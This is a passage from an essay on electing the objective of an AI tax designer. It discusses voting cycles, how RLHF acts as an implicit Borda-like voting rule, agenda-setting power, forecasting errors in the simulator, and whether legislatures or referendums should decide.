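| 150 | Flat tax | Doubling 40 and 60, by 4 votes to 1 |

Votes over objectives now cycle in the same way as votes over taxes. The households on 40 and 60 thousand also vote to double the weight of the richest household rather than the weights of the two poorest, because they prefer the resulting tax, even if they see no moral reason to favour the rich. The winning weights may therefore be a poor guide to what voters consider fair.

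*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and Si, 2026) studies rules for combining people's conflicting wishes about an algorithm that affects all of them. It shows that voters have no reason to lie under a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preference. But a lottery would then decide the tax law, which in the λ example would mean a 40% chance of no tax and a 20% chance each of a rate of 33%, 50% or close to 67%.

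They also derive rules that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Such a limit could stop the designer from taking 4 thousand from the poorest household, but someone must still decide how much harm is acceptable and what baseline to measure it from.

### Learning the objective from comparisons

Developers could show people pairs of taxes, instead of asking them for weights, and train a model to predict which tax they prefer. Many language models are trained in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such training combines many people's judgements into one objective and so acts as an implicit voting rule.

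The usual model gives each option a score *s* and predicts:

share of people who prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If people compare every pair equally often, options with more wins get higher scores, so the ranking is the same as the Borda count's.

The model therefore ranks the top-rate tax first among the three bracketed taxes, as the Borda count did. Adding a wasteful copy of the middle-band tax would again move the original middle-band tax into first place. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this weakness to near-copies, or clones, among the faults that alignment inherits from voting rules. In a tax vote, this weakness would give influence to whoever selected the pairs.

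*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites Conitzer and colleagues (2024) among the researchers who have argued that voting theory should inform how developers align AI with people's preferences. One condition that voting theory sets for a combined ranking is that A should rank above B if everybody prefers A to B. Training can violate even this condition when an option's score must be a weighted sum of its features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that violates it less often and can also learn from data containing majority cycles. However, no method can find a majority winner in a cycle, so the designer must settle it by some other principle.

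### Who sets up the vote

Even a vote on a single λ leaves a lot of power to the people who prepare it.

Officials choose the fallback that applies if voters reject the proposal. If the fallback is no tax, any λ above zero, however large, can win, because the designer's rate is always below the two thirds that the household on 40 thousand would accept. An official who wanted very high taxes could therefore propose a huge λ and win with the votes of the three poorest households.

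They also choose the family of objectives. With weights of 1/*y*^λ and a positive λ, a poorer household counts for more than a richer one, so voters cannot ask the designer to put the middle class ahead of the poor. Some people would welcome this limit, but it rules out, before anyone votes, the kind of policy that Director's law describes. An objective from another family could score taxes by total income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For the five households, this would give a flat rate of 39%, close to the 37% from a λ of 1, but the two rates may be further apart in other economies.

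The tax rate also depends on how the simulator measures wellbeing. With the λ of 0.86, the rate is 33% if the simulator uses income, but about 45% if it uses the logarithm of income. Both rates are consistent with the same vote, so a ballot that listed only λ would leave the choice between them to the programmers.

Koster and colleagues present letting people choose the rival rules as a safeguard, because it keeps people in control of the program. It also gives whoever chooses the rivals agenda power. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method that avoids hand-picked rivals. It starts with a random rule, asks people to vote between two runs of it, and trains the next version on the results. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Researchers still chose the game, the participants and the use of majority voting.

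### Wrong beliefs and wrong predictions

An accurate designer cannot correct voters' mistakes about their own interests. Suppose the household on 40 thousand again underestimates mean income and so wants a rate of 20%. If it is shown the tax rate that each λ produces, it will choose a λ of about 0.45. If the others vote as before, this λ wins, and the designer sets a rate of 20% instead of 33%.

A ballot could avoid this mistake by listing the final income of a household like hers under each λ, because she would then not need to know the mean. But those figures would be accurate only if the designer's forecasts were. Suppose the true loss from the tax is twice what the simulator assumes. At a rate of one third, the transfer is then 13.3 thousand instead of 16.7 thousand, and the household on 40 thousand ends up with 40 thousand, so it gains nothing from the tax it chose. A rate of one sixth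 would have left it with 41.7 thousand.

If voters suspected this error but could not correct the simulator, they could vote for a λ of about 0.36, which would make the designer set a rate of one sixth. They would be choosing the lower λ because they distrusted the forecast, but it would look as if they cared less about the poor. If engineers later fixed the simulator but kept this λ, the rate would be too low for the decisive voter.

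The designer could well make large forecasting errors because a new tax may put people in situations it has never observed. Tacchetti and colleagues note that models of human behaviour can perform poorly outside the conditions they were trained on. People may also behave strategically if they know the designer is learning from them. A rich household could cut its earnings for a year to mislead the designer into predicting that high rates lose revenue. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2020 that the simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to avoid tax by shifting income between tax periods, although the designer still performed well.

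### A popular vote or an elected legislature

A vote on the objective would make public how much a poor household counts relative to a rich one. Legislatures rarely state this weight, and it is hard to infer from the taxes they pass. Once it is published as λ, opponents can campaign to change it. A separate vote on λ also prevents party leaders from tying the tax to unrelated measures, as Congress did when it put tax cuts and spending reductions in one bill in 2025.

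However, most people would understand a tax rate more easily than an abstract number like λ. As the five-household example shows, a self-interested majority would obtain the same tax by voting on either one, so voting on λ does not make the result more impartial. Impartiality would have to come from the voters' motives or from uncertainty about their future incomes.

Delegation to elected representatives has other advantages. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that training an AI on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Legislators can question the simulator's builders, hear from people the tax would hurt, and change the tax when a forecast proves wrong. Koster and colleagues likewise want elected representatives to keep control of how policy is implemented, and reject the idea that their results support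 government by AI.

These advantages depend on how well the legislature works. A committee that controls the tax bill could also control the designer's objective, choose a simulator that favours its preferred tax and present the result as a technical finding. Representatives who depend on swing voters may give little weight to loyal or poorly informed groups. Delegation is therefore easier to defend if the legislature publishes the objective and the simulator, and lets outsiders test how the tax changes under other assumptions.

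The legislature could also adopt the formula as an ordinary law and let voters reject it in a referendum. Taxes would still adjust automatically, which is the main benefit of electing an objective, and later legislators could correct mistakes. If voters reject the formula, the existing tax should remain in place, because almost any formula would pass if the alternative were no redistribution at all.
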